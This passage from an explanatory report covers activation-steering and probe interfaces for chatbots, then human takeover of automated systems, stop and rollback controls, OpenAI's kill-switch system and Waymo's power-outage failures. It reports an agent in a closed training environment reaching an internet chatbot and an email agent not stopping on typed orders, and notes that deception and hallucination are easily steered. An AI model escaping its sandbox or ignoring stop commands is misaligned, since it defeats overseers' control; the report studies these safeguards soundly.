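The number d is the slider's position. At d = 0.4, the activation (2, 1) becomes (2.8, 0.6), which scores 1, the same as the average formal answer. At d = 5, it becomes (12, −4) and scores 5.6. The later layers have probably never processed an activation like this, so the text may become incoherent.

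The vector also contains any other differences between the two sets of answers. If the formal answers were longer, turning up a slider labelled "formality" will also lengthen the text.

### TalkTuner and the chatbot's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes what seems to be the first complete prototype for reading and adjusting a model's internal state in ordinary chats. The prototype, TalkTuner, has a panel beside the conversation that shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. The estimates come from probes, which are classifiers applied to the model's activations. The researchers trained them on 13,900 invented conversations in which language models played users of known age, gender and so on. To estimate age in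 a real conversation, for example, TalkTuner adds the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" and applies the probe to the activations at that sentence's last word.

A user who dislikes one of the model's guesses about them can set a different one. TalkTuner then adds a vector to the activations in ten of the model's layers while the model writes a new answer. Chen and colleagues tested this with 30 questions for each attribute. One asked how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 had to work out which answer was meant for which user. Chen and colleagues tried vectors from the probes that read the guesses and from separate probes trained for control.

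| | Age | Gender | Education | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in reading invented conversations | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Success in changing answers, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Success in changing answers, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly less accurate at reading, so the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best one for changing it. These success rates show that pinning moved answers the intended way, but they don't measure whether the answers were still good.

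Pinning could also change the facts in an answer. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. With the user's status set to low, it said there were no direct flights. A poorer user might get that answer without touching any control, and would have no reason to doubt it. However, pinning pushes the activations by a fixed, fairly large amount, so it may exaggerate the bias in normal use.

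Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Most were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates. After six turns of conversation, the panel was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

When the panel is wrong about a user, either the probe has misread the model or the model has represented the user incorrectly. One man's panel showed him as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The panel matched the model's internal state, which explained the advice. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this. A user trying to understand odd advice needs the panel to show accurately how the model represents them, and the 78% figure doesn't measure that.

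Eight participants were surprised that such a picture of them existed or was so accurate. Five found it uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Participants still strongly wanted to see the panel (6.11 out of 7) and use its controls (6.00). Nearly half discovered biased answers by changing the settings. One who had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got an eight-day one after lowering his status setting. Three got more detailed answers with their gender set to male. One of the women said it "made me sad" that the settings for a better answer didn't match her profile.

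Such discoveries lowered people's trust, while ten participants connected their trust to how accurately the panel described them. It is reasonable to trust a chatbot less because it withholds information, but a correct guess about a user's age is a weaker reason to trust it more, since the chatbot can get the age right and still be wrong about flights.

Pinning makes it easy to ask why the chatbot gave one answer and not another, which is the kind of question Miller found people usually have in mind. Participants could also have typed "I am a man" and compared the replies, but few would have thought of it without the panel. The study didn't count how many biases people find by typing, or ask participants to predict the chatbot's answers.

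### Predicting a custom chatbot's character

While TalkTuner displays a model's internal representation of the user, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) displays the likely character of a chatbot the user is designing. People design chatbots by writing a system prompt, and an instruction to be supportive can make the chatbot sycophantic. The researchers made trait vectors for eight scales, such as empathetic to unempathetic and honest to sycophantic. They scored the activations at the end of the system prompt, before any conversation, and showed the scores in a circular chart.

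Eighty people each wrote a prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted the chatbot's traits. Only 42 of them then saw the chart. All 80 chatted with their chatbot for ten minutes and could revise the prompt.

The predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, truthful and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

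The chart did not change what people did. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts with it and 1.58 without it, and their finished chatbots had similar scores. They were no more confident with the chart that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet they rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and rated their desire to see it again 6.05.

After the chat, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than those who had not (5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7). This is weak evidence for Karny and colleagues' conclusion that the chart increased trust. The group with the chart started with slightly higher trust, and the change from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups. Of ten questionnaire comparisons, only the trust rating after the chat reached significance (p = 0.042).

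If the chart did raise trust, little in the results justified the increase. The chatbots were no better, and their designers had not become measurably better at foreseeing problems. The chart did give a useful warning to one participant, who had asked for truth and honesty. It indicated that the chatbot gave these little priority, and the chatbot then said something false. Extra trust would be warranted if people regularly noticed such warnings and acted on them, but the number of revisions suggests they didn't.

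### Are activation scores a fair standard for judging users?

To say that participants "misjudged" a trait assumes that the activation score is the right answer. There are several reasons to doubt that.

The scale is arbitrary. For empathy, a score of 1 matches the most extreme prompts that another language model wrote for the researchers. Participants couldn't know this when they chose a number from 0 to 10. Their predictions still correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, so people who expected more empathy tended to get more of it. They may have understood their chatbots fairly well but used the scale differently from the researchers.

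Each person also gave only eight ratings, one for each pair of opposites, so someone who overrated honesty was likely to underrate sycophancy too. Karny and colleagues counted this as two errors. The same happened with casual and formal, and with funny and serious. Still, all eight scales had an error at one end or the other. The researchers acknowledge that converting the coarse ratings may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

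The scores have flaws. The researchers checked them against prompts written to express a trait at five levels. The intended level explained 90% of the variation in scores for the best trait but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. The researchers did not compare the scores with what the chatbots then said, so if a participant expected an honest chatbot and the score indicated otherwise, either could have been right. Independent readers could determine which by rating the conversations.

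The same team improved the method in a larger experiment, using a bigger model, six traits and finer rating scales (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*). The intended level of each trait now explained at least 90% of the variation in its score. The team assigned 246 people to see no chart, a fixed chart based on the system prompt, or a chart that changed after every message and highlighted the biggest shift. People who saw either chart estimated the scores more accurately than people who saw none, by about a third of a standard deviation. The changing chart did better than the fixed one by a similar margin. The charts also reduced people's overconfidence about predicting the chatbot, an improvement on the first study.

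However, the experiment measured people against the scores shown in the charts, so someone who remembered the chart would do well without understanding anything about the chatbot. The result shows that ordinary users can read and remember such a display, but not that they would be better at noticing when a chatbot had begun to flatter them.

Flattery may also be hard for the display to detect. In simulated conversations with the assistant version of the chatbot, messages designed to make it more empathetic raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages designed to make it sycophantic raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The messages may not have made the model much more sycophantic, or the vector may be insensitive to sycophancy. A user looking at the chart couldn't tell which.

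### Three ways to set a preference

Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, let users steer a chatbot towards their own tastes, for example towards cheap or expensive restaurants. They built three versions:

- **Select:** the user moves a slider from −100 to 100 at any time.
- **Calibrate:** before the chat, the user chooses between pairs of sample answers until the two look about the same, much like an eye test.
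- **Learn:** the software adjusts the setting when the user's messages express dissatisfaction, and displays the result.

Fourteen people rated their preferences from 1 to 10, then used all three, as well as an ordinary chatbot without steering, to plan gifts, holidays, restaurant visits and meals. Bo and colleagues measured how closely the chatbots' answers matched these ratings by comparing the answers with online reviews of, for example, cheap and expensive places. The correlation was 0.59 with Calibrate, 0.46 with Select, 0.26 with Learn and 0.11 with the ordinary chatbot. Only the correlations for Calibrate and Select were statistically significant.

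The calibration failed badly for one participant. It set their preference to budget gifts, and they had to keep asking for "reputable or designer options". These requests did change the answers, so the participant could correct for the wrong setting in ordinary language.

Participants did not rate any of the steered chatbots significantly higher than the ordinary one for satisfaction, control or likelihood of reuse. They expected the steered ones to remember their preferences better, but the study had no later session to test this. Six people were most likely to reuse Select, five Learn and three Calibrate. One participant disliked Learn's running estimate of their taste because it "felt judgy", and another pointed out that a user and a chatbot may understand a number on a slider differently.

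The comparison favoured steering because the ordinary chatbot, which Bo and colleagues describe as a relatively weak baseline, offered no help with stating preferences. A short form with the question "How much do you want to spend?" might have done as well as any of the three steerable chatbots.

### Sliders that nobody had to design

Someone had to choose "budget" and "luxury" in advance. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) instead finds sliders automatically for whatever the user is writing. It has the model write 30 versions of the text and averages the activations for each. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions in which the versions differ most. A second language model compares the texts at the two ends of each direction and names the slider. For an urgent message to colleagues about a crashed system, the sliders were Urgency,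 Formality and Directness.

Sixteen people, all regular users of AI writing tools, revised texts with these sliders and by typing requests to the same model.

| | Typed requests | Sliders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per task | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |
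| Would rather use for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to change, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to request those changes. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't find the word for it until they saw a slider called Dissonance.

Even so, only half would choose the sliders for their own writing. People who preferred typing liked being able to say exactly what they wanted, and several wanted both typing and sliders. The full program allows both, but the researchers told people in the slider condition to rely on the sliders. Nobody independently judged the finished texts, so the sliders may have saved time but slightly lowered the quality in ways the writers didn't notice.

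Automatic discovery is also limited to the ways in which the 30 versions differ. If all of them are too cheerful, no slider for cheerfulness will appear, but the user can type in her own dimension, as five participants did.

The labels were helpful but imprecise. When participants rated whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, the median was 4.5 out of 7, barely above neutral. For one text, the program offered both "Vivid" and "Sensational", and a user could hardly guess the difference. Thirteen people checked the effects in a view that highlighted every changed word. This is easy with a short message, but a user could miss a side effect in a long report.

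### Steering helps, then harms

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) is the most systematic test of steering's limits. Bas and Novak steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the behaviour usually grew more pronounced up to a low to moderate setting and then faded, while the answers steadily became less coherent and less relevant to the question. Raising the strength too far may therefore give users less of the trait they wanted.

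GPT-4.1 scored how well answers displayed the behaviour, and the table gives the average scores out of 100. The prompts simply told the model to act that way.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

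Bas and Novak think steering can shift a model's general disposition but cannot supply knowledge. For example, a steering vector may change the tone of an answer without adding facts about Curie's life. Steering had inconsistent effects on formatting. It produced double spacing well but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

Answers were much worse with steering than with prompting. Relevance averaged 44 out of 100 compared with about 80, and coherence averaged 49 compared with about 88. These averages seem to include settings well past the peak, so a slider with a sensible range would reduce quality less. Bo and colleagues limited their slider to the range in which answer quality held up. Finding that range requires testing each model and trait, because the obvious shortcut of measuring how far apart a behaviour's positive and negative examples lie didn't work. Bas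 and Novak found almost no correlation between that distance and how well steering worked (r = −0.045).

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) explains part of steering's weakness. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every word, but Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes the activations and found strong effects at some words and almost none at others. Their method learns from successful prompts how strongly to steer at each word. They tested it on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and compared the methods at equal coherence.

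| Model | Ordinary steering | New method | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Ordinary steering looks much worse here than in Bas and Novak's results for harmful tendencies, even though both used the same Llama-3.1-8B model. This may be because the comparison here required equal coherence, while Bas and Novak scored how strongly the behaviour appeared regardless of the effect on the rest of the answer.

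Varying the steering strength from word to word accounts for only some of the improvement. A version that kept the strength constant, but steered every layer with vectors trained to imitate prompts, scored between 83.6 and 95.8. Prompting still worked better for some precise formatting instructions, of which Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% when prompted and at most 71.9% when steered. Combining the two methods raised this to 93.1%, which supports the DimSteer participants' request for sliders and typing in one interface. In a broader test with 500 concepts, the new method beat prompting overall, but with the smaller of two models its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

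### Most users can't reach the activations

All of these prototypes run on open models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, which the researchers could host themselves. Bo and colleagues could not use closed models because steering requires direct access to the activations. People who use ChatGPT or Claude through an app don't have that access, so only the company could add such a slider.

Sliders can also work without directly editing the model's activations. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders for eight traits, and the software added their settings to the prompt with every message. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) describes a box with physical sliders for five traits, where GPT-4o rewrites the chatbot's replies according to the settings. Both methods can be used with closed models. A user couldn't tell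 from the slider which method it uses, and for most purposes she wouldn't need to.

Choosing good sliders does not depend on access to the model's internal state either. Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight other people to judge sets of slider names without trying the sliders. They rated 81% of DimSteer's names as useful, compared with 84% of the names a commercial chatbot suggested. DimSteer's names were more often both useful and unexpected (29%, compared with 17%).

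Access matters more for reading. A user can ask a chatbot what it assumes about her, but the answer may be unfaithful.

### A slider or a plain request?

**Clarity.** A slider suits matters of degree, such as making an email slightly warmer, and tastes that the user recognises but can't name. But a setting of 40 on a scale from budget to luxury means nothing outside the program. Ana's limit of 900 euros is clear in words, while a slider could express it only as a general lean towards cheap hotels. Corrections of fact also need words, because no slider can express "use the date in the second email".

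**Persistence.** The software stores a slider's setting outside the conversation and applies it to every answer, so compaction can't remove it. A prompt that the software resends each time lasts just as well, so this advantage isn't specific to steering. Each trait vector is specific to one model, so developers would have to make and test new ones after an update. DimSteer's sliders last only for the current piece of writing. Some of Bo and colleagues' participants didn't want lasting settings, because their tastes change or differ between work and home.

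**Safety.** Anyone reviewing a conversation can read a request, but they may not be able to tell from the text that someone moved a slider last month. The old setting may also conflict with what the user asks for now. When Bo and colleagues added preferences about cost to prompts for five steered models, only one model's answers changed significantly. They chose that model for their study, but a product built on one of the others might keep recommending budget hotels to someone who had just asked for a luxurious one. Harmful tendencies are also among the easier things to steer. Bas and Novak raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points compared with prompting, so companies should be careful about which traits they let people turn up.

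Planted text can override a user's written request, but it can't reword a vector that the software adds. Neither method enforces a limit the way a spending cap does. Even at its maximum, a "caution" slider might only make Ana's agent less likely to buy a non-refundable fare. Sliders are best for manner and taste, where a miss does little harm and the user can see the result.

### Activations translated into sentences

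Four percentages or a circular chart can show only what a designer chose to measure. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes two language models trained together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information from the activation. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

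The descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers investigate a real fault, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with foreign-language replies.

Editing a description can also steer the model. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the description of a half-finished rhyme. They then used the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions as a steering vector. It worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Correcting a sentence would be a more natural control for a non-expert than a slider, but this method is too unreliable for a product.

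The descriptions also contain false statements. They usually get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a king the text never mentioned. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for claims that recur across neighbouring words. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a reduction in false claims, but also finds that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

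In another approach, *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. A user might ask what the model assumes about her income and get a direct reply. The reply can leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle failed to report some concepts present in the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) looks for a measure of how likely an oracle's answer is to be right, which a lay user would need even more than a researcher does.

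Different tools can also give different accounts of the same activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared an oracle with one of Anthropic's describing models and found that their answers shared only a minority of concepts. AI monitors identified the true account somewhat better from the describing model's text than from the oracle's.

Anyone can try the describing models on open language models through a public website, but no study seems to have tested them with ordinary users. The published tests rely on researchers and AI auditors, who can check a claim by other means. A casual user would see a fluent paragraph about what the model has assumed, with a plausible theme and some invented details, and would have nothing to check it against. Karvonen and colleagues also got poor results when they gave AI agents tools for reading activations, which is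 another reason for caution.

A study with non-experts could borrow TalkTuner's set-up. Some participants would see a written description of the model's assumptions, others would see them as four percentages, and others would see only the chat. All would then predict how the chatbot's advice would change if they gave a different age or income, and the researchers would compare these predictions with its actual answers.

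## What does it take to stop an autonomous system or take over from it?

An operator whose agent is deleting her email has to stop it at once, and may then have to finish the job herself. Engineers call it a takeover when an operator takes direct control of a task the system was carrying out. Designers of aircraft, power plants and partly automated cars have long relied on takeovers as the last safeguard, assuming that a person who has been watching a machine can do its work when it fails.

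### Why the person in reserve is badly prepared

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued against that assumption, writing mainly about industrial plants. She begins with designers who consider people unreliable and automate as much as they can, leaving the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

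Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, even an attentive operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

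Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. She then has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from her own corrections. The job will also be harder than usual, because she takes over only when something has gone wrong.

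The operator also needs two kinds of knowledge. One is a general understanding of the process, which people acquire by using it and seeing the results. The other is a sense of what the process is doing at the moment, which operators who ran plants by hand got by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Someone who has to act suddenly must do so with very little information.

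Experiments support two parts of this argument, the limits on attention and the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators. Bainbridge was making a forecast when she warned that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The argument also depends on failures being rare, because an operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

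If she is right, automation should improve routine work and make recovery from failures harder. The experiments she reviews had more mixed results. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. How much automation helps during a failure therefore seems to depend on how busy the operator would be without it.

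### The wrong mode: Asiana flight 214

An operator can also take the wrong action because she is mistaken about what the machine is doing. Many machines have modes that change what an input does. A driver who presses the accelerator without realising that the car is in reverse makes a mode error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes such errors as a joint breakdown between a user who loses track of the mode and a machine whose response depends on it. Automation makes mode errors more likely, because the machine can change mode without the operator intending it.

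The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes a Boeing 777's approach to San Francisco in good visibility on 6 July 2013. The plane was too high, so the pilot at the controls selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. But the plane was already below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the autopilot started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to maintain speed, to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. Neither he nor the two colleagues monitoring the approach noticed the change.

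At 500 feet the plane was flying at the correct speed of 137 knots, but it was slowing rapidly. It was also descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing then. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the plane could no longer do it. It struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

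NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the loss of speed control to the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic". He had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control. The autothrottle would have returned to maintaining 137 knots if the crew had turned off both flight directors, displays that guide the pilot's steering, at the same time, but they turned them off at different times.

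The accident fits Bainbridge's argument about practice. The NTSB presentation *Operational Factors* notes that the airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible and pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. Investigators concluded that if the pilot had done more manual flying in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. But they also listed fatigue, poor communication, inadequate documentation and an instructor on his first flight in that role, so the accident cannot show how much lost practice contributed.

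Users of AI agents also have to keep track of modes. A user who wrongly thinks her agent is set to ask before it acts may let it start a task she would otherwise have supervised closely.

### How long does a driver need?

Drivers of partly automated cars sometimes have only seconds to do what Bainbridge's operators had minutes to do. The car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may watch a video. When the car reaches its limits, it requests a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake.

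One study in the review covers 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, with average takeover times of 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. Another covers 520 cases from published research, with averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79 seconds.

The average response time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. Suppose nine drivers need 2 seconds and a tenth needs 9. The average is 2.7 seconds, and a car that gives everyone that much warning leaves the tenth driver 6.3 seconds short.

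Very long warnings cause trouble as well. Longer warnings generally lead to slower but better takeovers, and beyond some point the improvement stops. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose warnings that adapt to the driver:

time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer

Takeover time is hard to predict. Liang and colleagues identified 23 factors that affect it, including urgency, traffic and what the driver was doing, and many of these factors affect one another. They consider adaptive warnings promising but in need of more research. Results from driving simulators can also differ substantially from those in real cars.

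A driver can take over quickly without understanding the situation. Takeover time is measured only until her first deliberate movement, which could be the wrong one. Drivers put their hands back on the wheel about equally fast in different situations, probably because this is mostly a reflex, so checking only for hands on the wheel is a poor test of whether a driver is ready.

### What should the display show?

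A display could shorten this preparation by showing the operator the system's goals and predictions. Bainbridge discusses a simple version, which puts the target values beside the actual ones so the operator can see any deviation. She points out that this helps only someone who is looking. An operator who has never seen the computer fail won't watch the screen for failures. And if the computer can calculate the target values, it could also compare them with the actual ones and sound an alarm.

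The Asiana crew's instruments showed the falling airspeed, but the crew did not act on it in time. The aircraft also had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruising. The NTSB recommended one for landings that would account for height and engine response time. Such an alert would use a simple forecast to warn the crew while they could still recover, whereas with a speed reading they have to work out how much time they have.

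Displays can add work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's. A display that shows only what matters in normal operation may hide the first signs of trouble. Bainbridge also speculates that people might learn less about a process from a display so clear that they never have to think. She offers no experiment on this, but the Magentic-UI results point in a similar direction, since users who missed an error were more confident with the clearer interface.

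Her firmest recommendations are modest. The operator must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, and should not have to switch between screens to gather the information for one decision. The system should also fail obviously. An automatic controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault keeps the readings normal until it no longer can, and then leaves the operator with a much worse problem. An agent that works around one error after another without reporting them could do the same to its user.

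### Pause, stop, takeover and rollback

Products often put a single stop button on the screen, but operators may want any of four things from it.

| Control | What it does | Ana's trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Holds the next action and keeps the task ready to resume | The agent waits while she checks the wedding date |
| Stop | Ends the task | The agent makes no further bookings |
| Takeover | Passes the unfinished task to the operator | She completes the hotel form herself |
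| Rollback | Reverses actions already completed | The airline cancels the flight and refunds her |

Pausing is enough when the operator merely has a doubt, while stopping is right when she no longer trusts the agent.

For any of these to work, the command has to reach the system by a route the system does not control. Typed orders to stop, like Summer Yue's, go through the model, so a stop control should instead act on the software that runs the agent or on the agent's access to other services. Revoking the agent's password to a mailbox, for example, works even if nobody can find the machine the agent is running on.

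The control also has to handle actions that are half finished. If Ana's agent has sent the payment but not yet received the booking number, stopping it could leave her with a charge and no record of what she bought. Databases avoid such problems with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A booking that involves an airline, a hotel and a bank has no such guarantee. The software can still record each action before starting it, so that Ana at least knows which companies to contact.

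The safe state for an autonomous system depends on its task. An email agent is usually safe when it does nothing. Bainbridge distinguishes processes that can simply be shut down from those that must first be stabilised, such as an aircraft in flight. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she would make it automatic. An operator can shut a process down by hand if there are several minutes to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant.

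Undoing is the least reliable of the four. Software can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it can't take back an email that the wedding guests have already read. Often the best remedy is a second action that makes up for the first, such as an apology or a cancellation, which may involve a fee.

### What a 35-second stop covers

AI companies also need stop controls for the models they are developing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* announced a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. Each time a job needs the model to produce more text, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if somebody has marked the job as stopped. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because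 the software temporarily stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

This satisfies the requirement for a separate route because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The system also fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it is working again. That is a sensible safe state for research, where it would interrupt an experiment, but it would be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

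Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. An agent that acts every two seconds could take 17 more actions, and one of them could delete a whole folder. Halting the model's output may not end programs the agent has already started, so a complete stop has to end those too.

The 35 seconds start only once somebody, or some monitoring program, has decided to intervene. The time for which a system keeps misbehaving has three parts:

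total = time to detect + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect

An incident two months earlier shows how much the first two can matter. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in a closed training environment found a way to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first succeeded, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

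The whole episode therefore lasted about 162 minutes. If the employee had decided to stop the run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and stopping it had taken 35 seconds, the episode would have lasted just under 16 minutes. An instant stop would have saved only another 35 seconds, while faster detection could have saved up to 12 minutes. Stan also reports that some experts doubt a single switch would be enough to stop large models already in public use, because these models run in many data centres built to keep working when one part fails.

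### The San Francisco power cut

One person can supervise many machines if they rarely need help, but the arrangement becomes fragile when they all need help at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage, which caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The resulting backlog delayed replies and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots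 in waves.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. In its own account, written days after the outage, Waymo admits the delays but does not say how many cars stalled. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually manage a dark junction alone, but enough of them stalled to obstruct emergency services.

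Staffing may not have been the only problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. Remote staff cannot answer a car that has lost its connection, however many of them are on duty. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology and law, notes that some taxis were blocking others. Remote staff who deal with each car separately may answer a car's request correctly and still leave it stuck behind another.

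### How many cars can one person serve?

Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote employees it has for each car, but invented figures can show how such a system fails. Suppose each car makes one request every five hours, or 0.2 an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer. The number of cars one person can serve is

cars = (60 × share of time spent answering) ÷ (requests per car per hour × minutes per request)

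If she is busy only half the time, so that cars rarely have to wait, she can serve (60 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 1) = 150 cars.

Now suppose a power cut raises the rate to two requests per car per hour. Each request takes her one minute to answer, so even working without a break she can serve only 60 ÷ (2 × 1) = 30 cars. Her 150 cars initially send 300 requests an hour, and she can answer 60. The backlog grows by about four cars a minute at first, then more slowly, because waiting cars send no new requests. It levels off when 120 cars are standing still and the 30 still driving send 60 requests an hour, as many as she can answer. Each stopped car then waits about two hours for a reply.

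This simplified calculation leaves out the extra staff a real company would call in and the other cars that stalled ones would hold up. But it shows why a ratio that is comfortable on an ordinary day may be inadequate in an emergency. Requests that are usually independent all arrive for the same reason, and the company would need five times as many people within minutes to keep up.

Reducing the number of requests is more practical. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the outage, it gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but it also removes some human checks on a difficult manoeuvre. In a different kind of disaster, the cars may ask for help with different questions. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts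 Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

The cars also need something safe to do while they wait. Stopping in a traffic lane is acceptable for ten seconds but not for an hour. A car that pulled over by itself after a minute without a reply would still need help eventually, but it usually wouldn't be blocking an ambulance in the meantime. The same applies to agents. If somebody is running twenty at once, and a shared service fails and they all ask her what to do, each should be able to wait without holding a half-finished payment open.

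### Does supervising agents wear people down?

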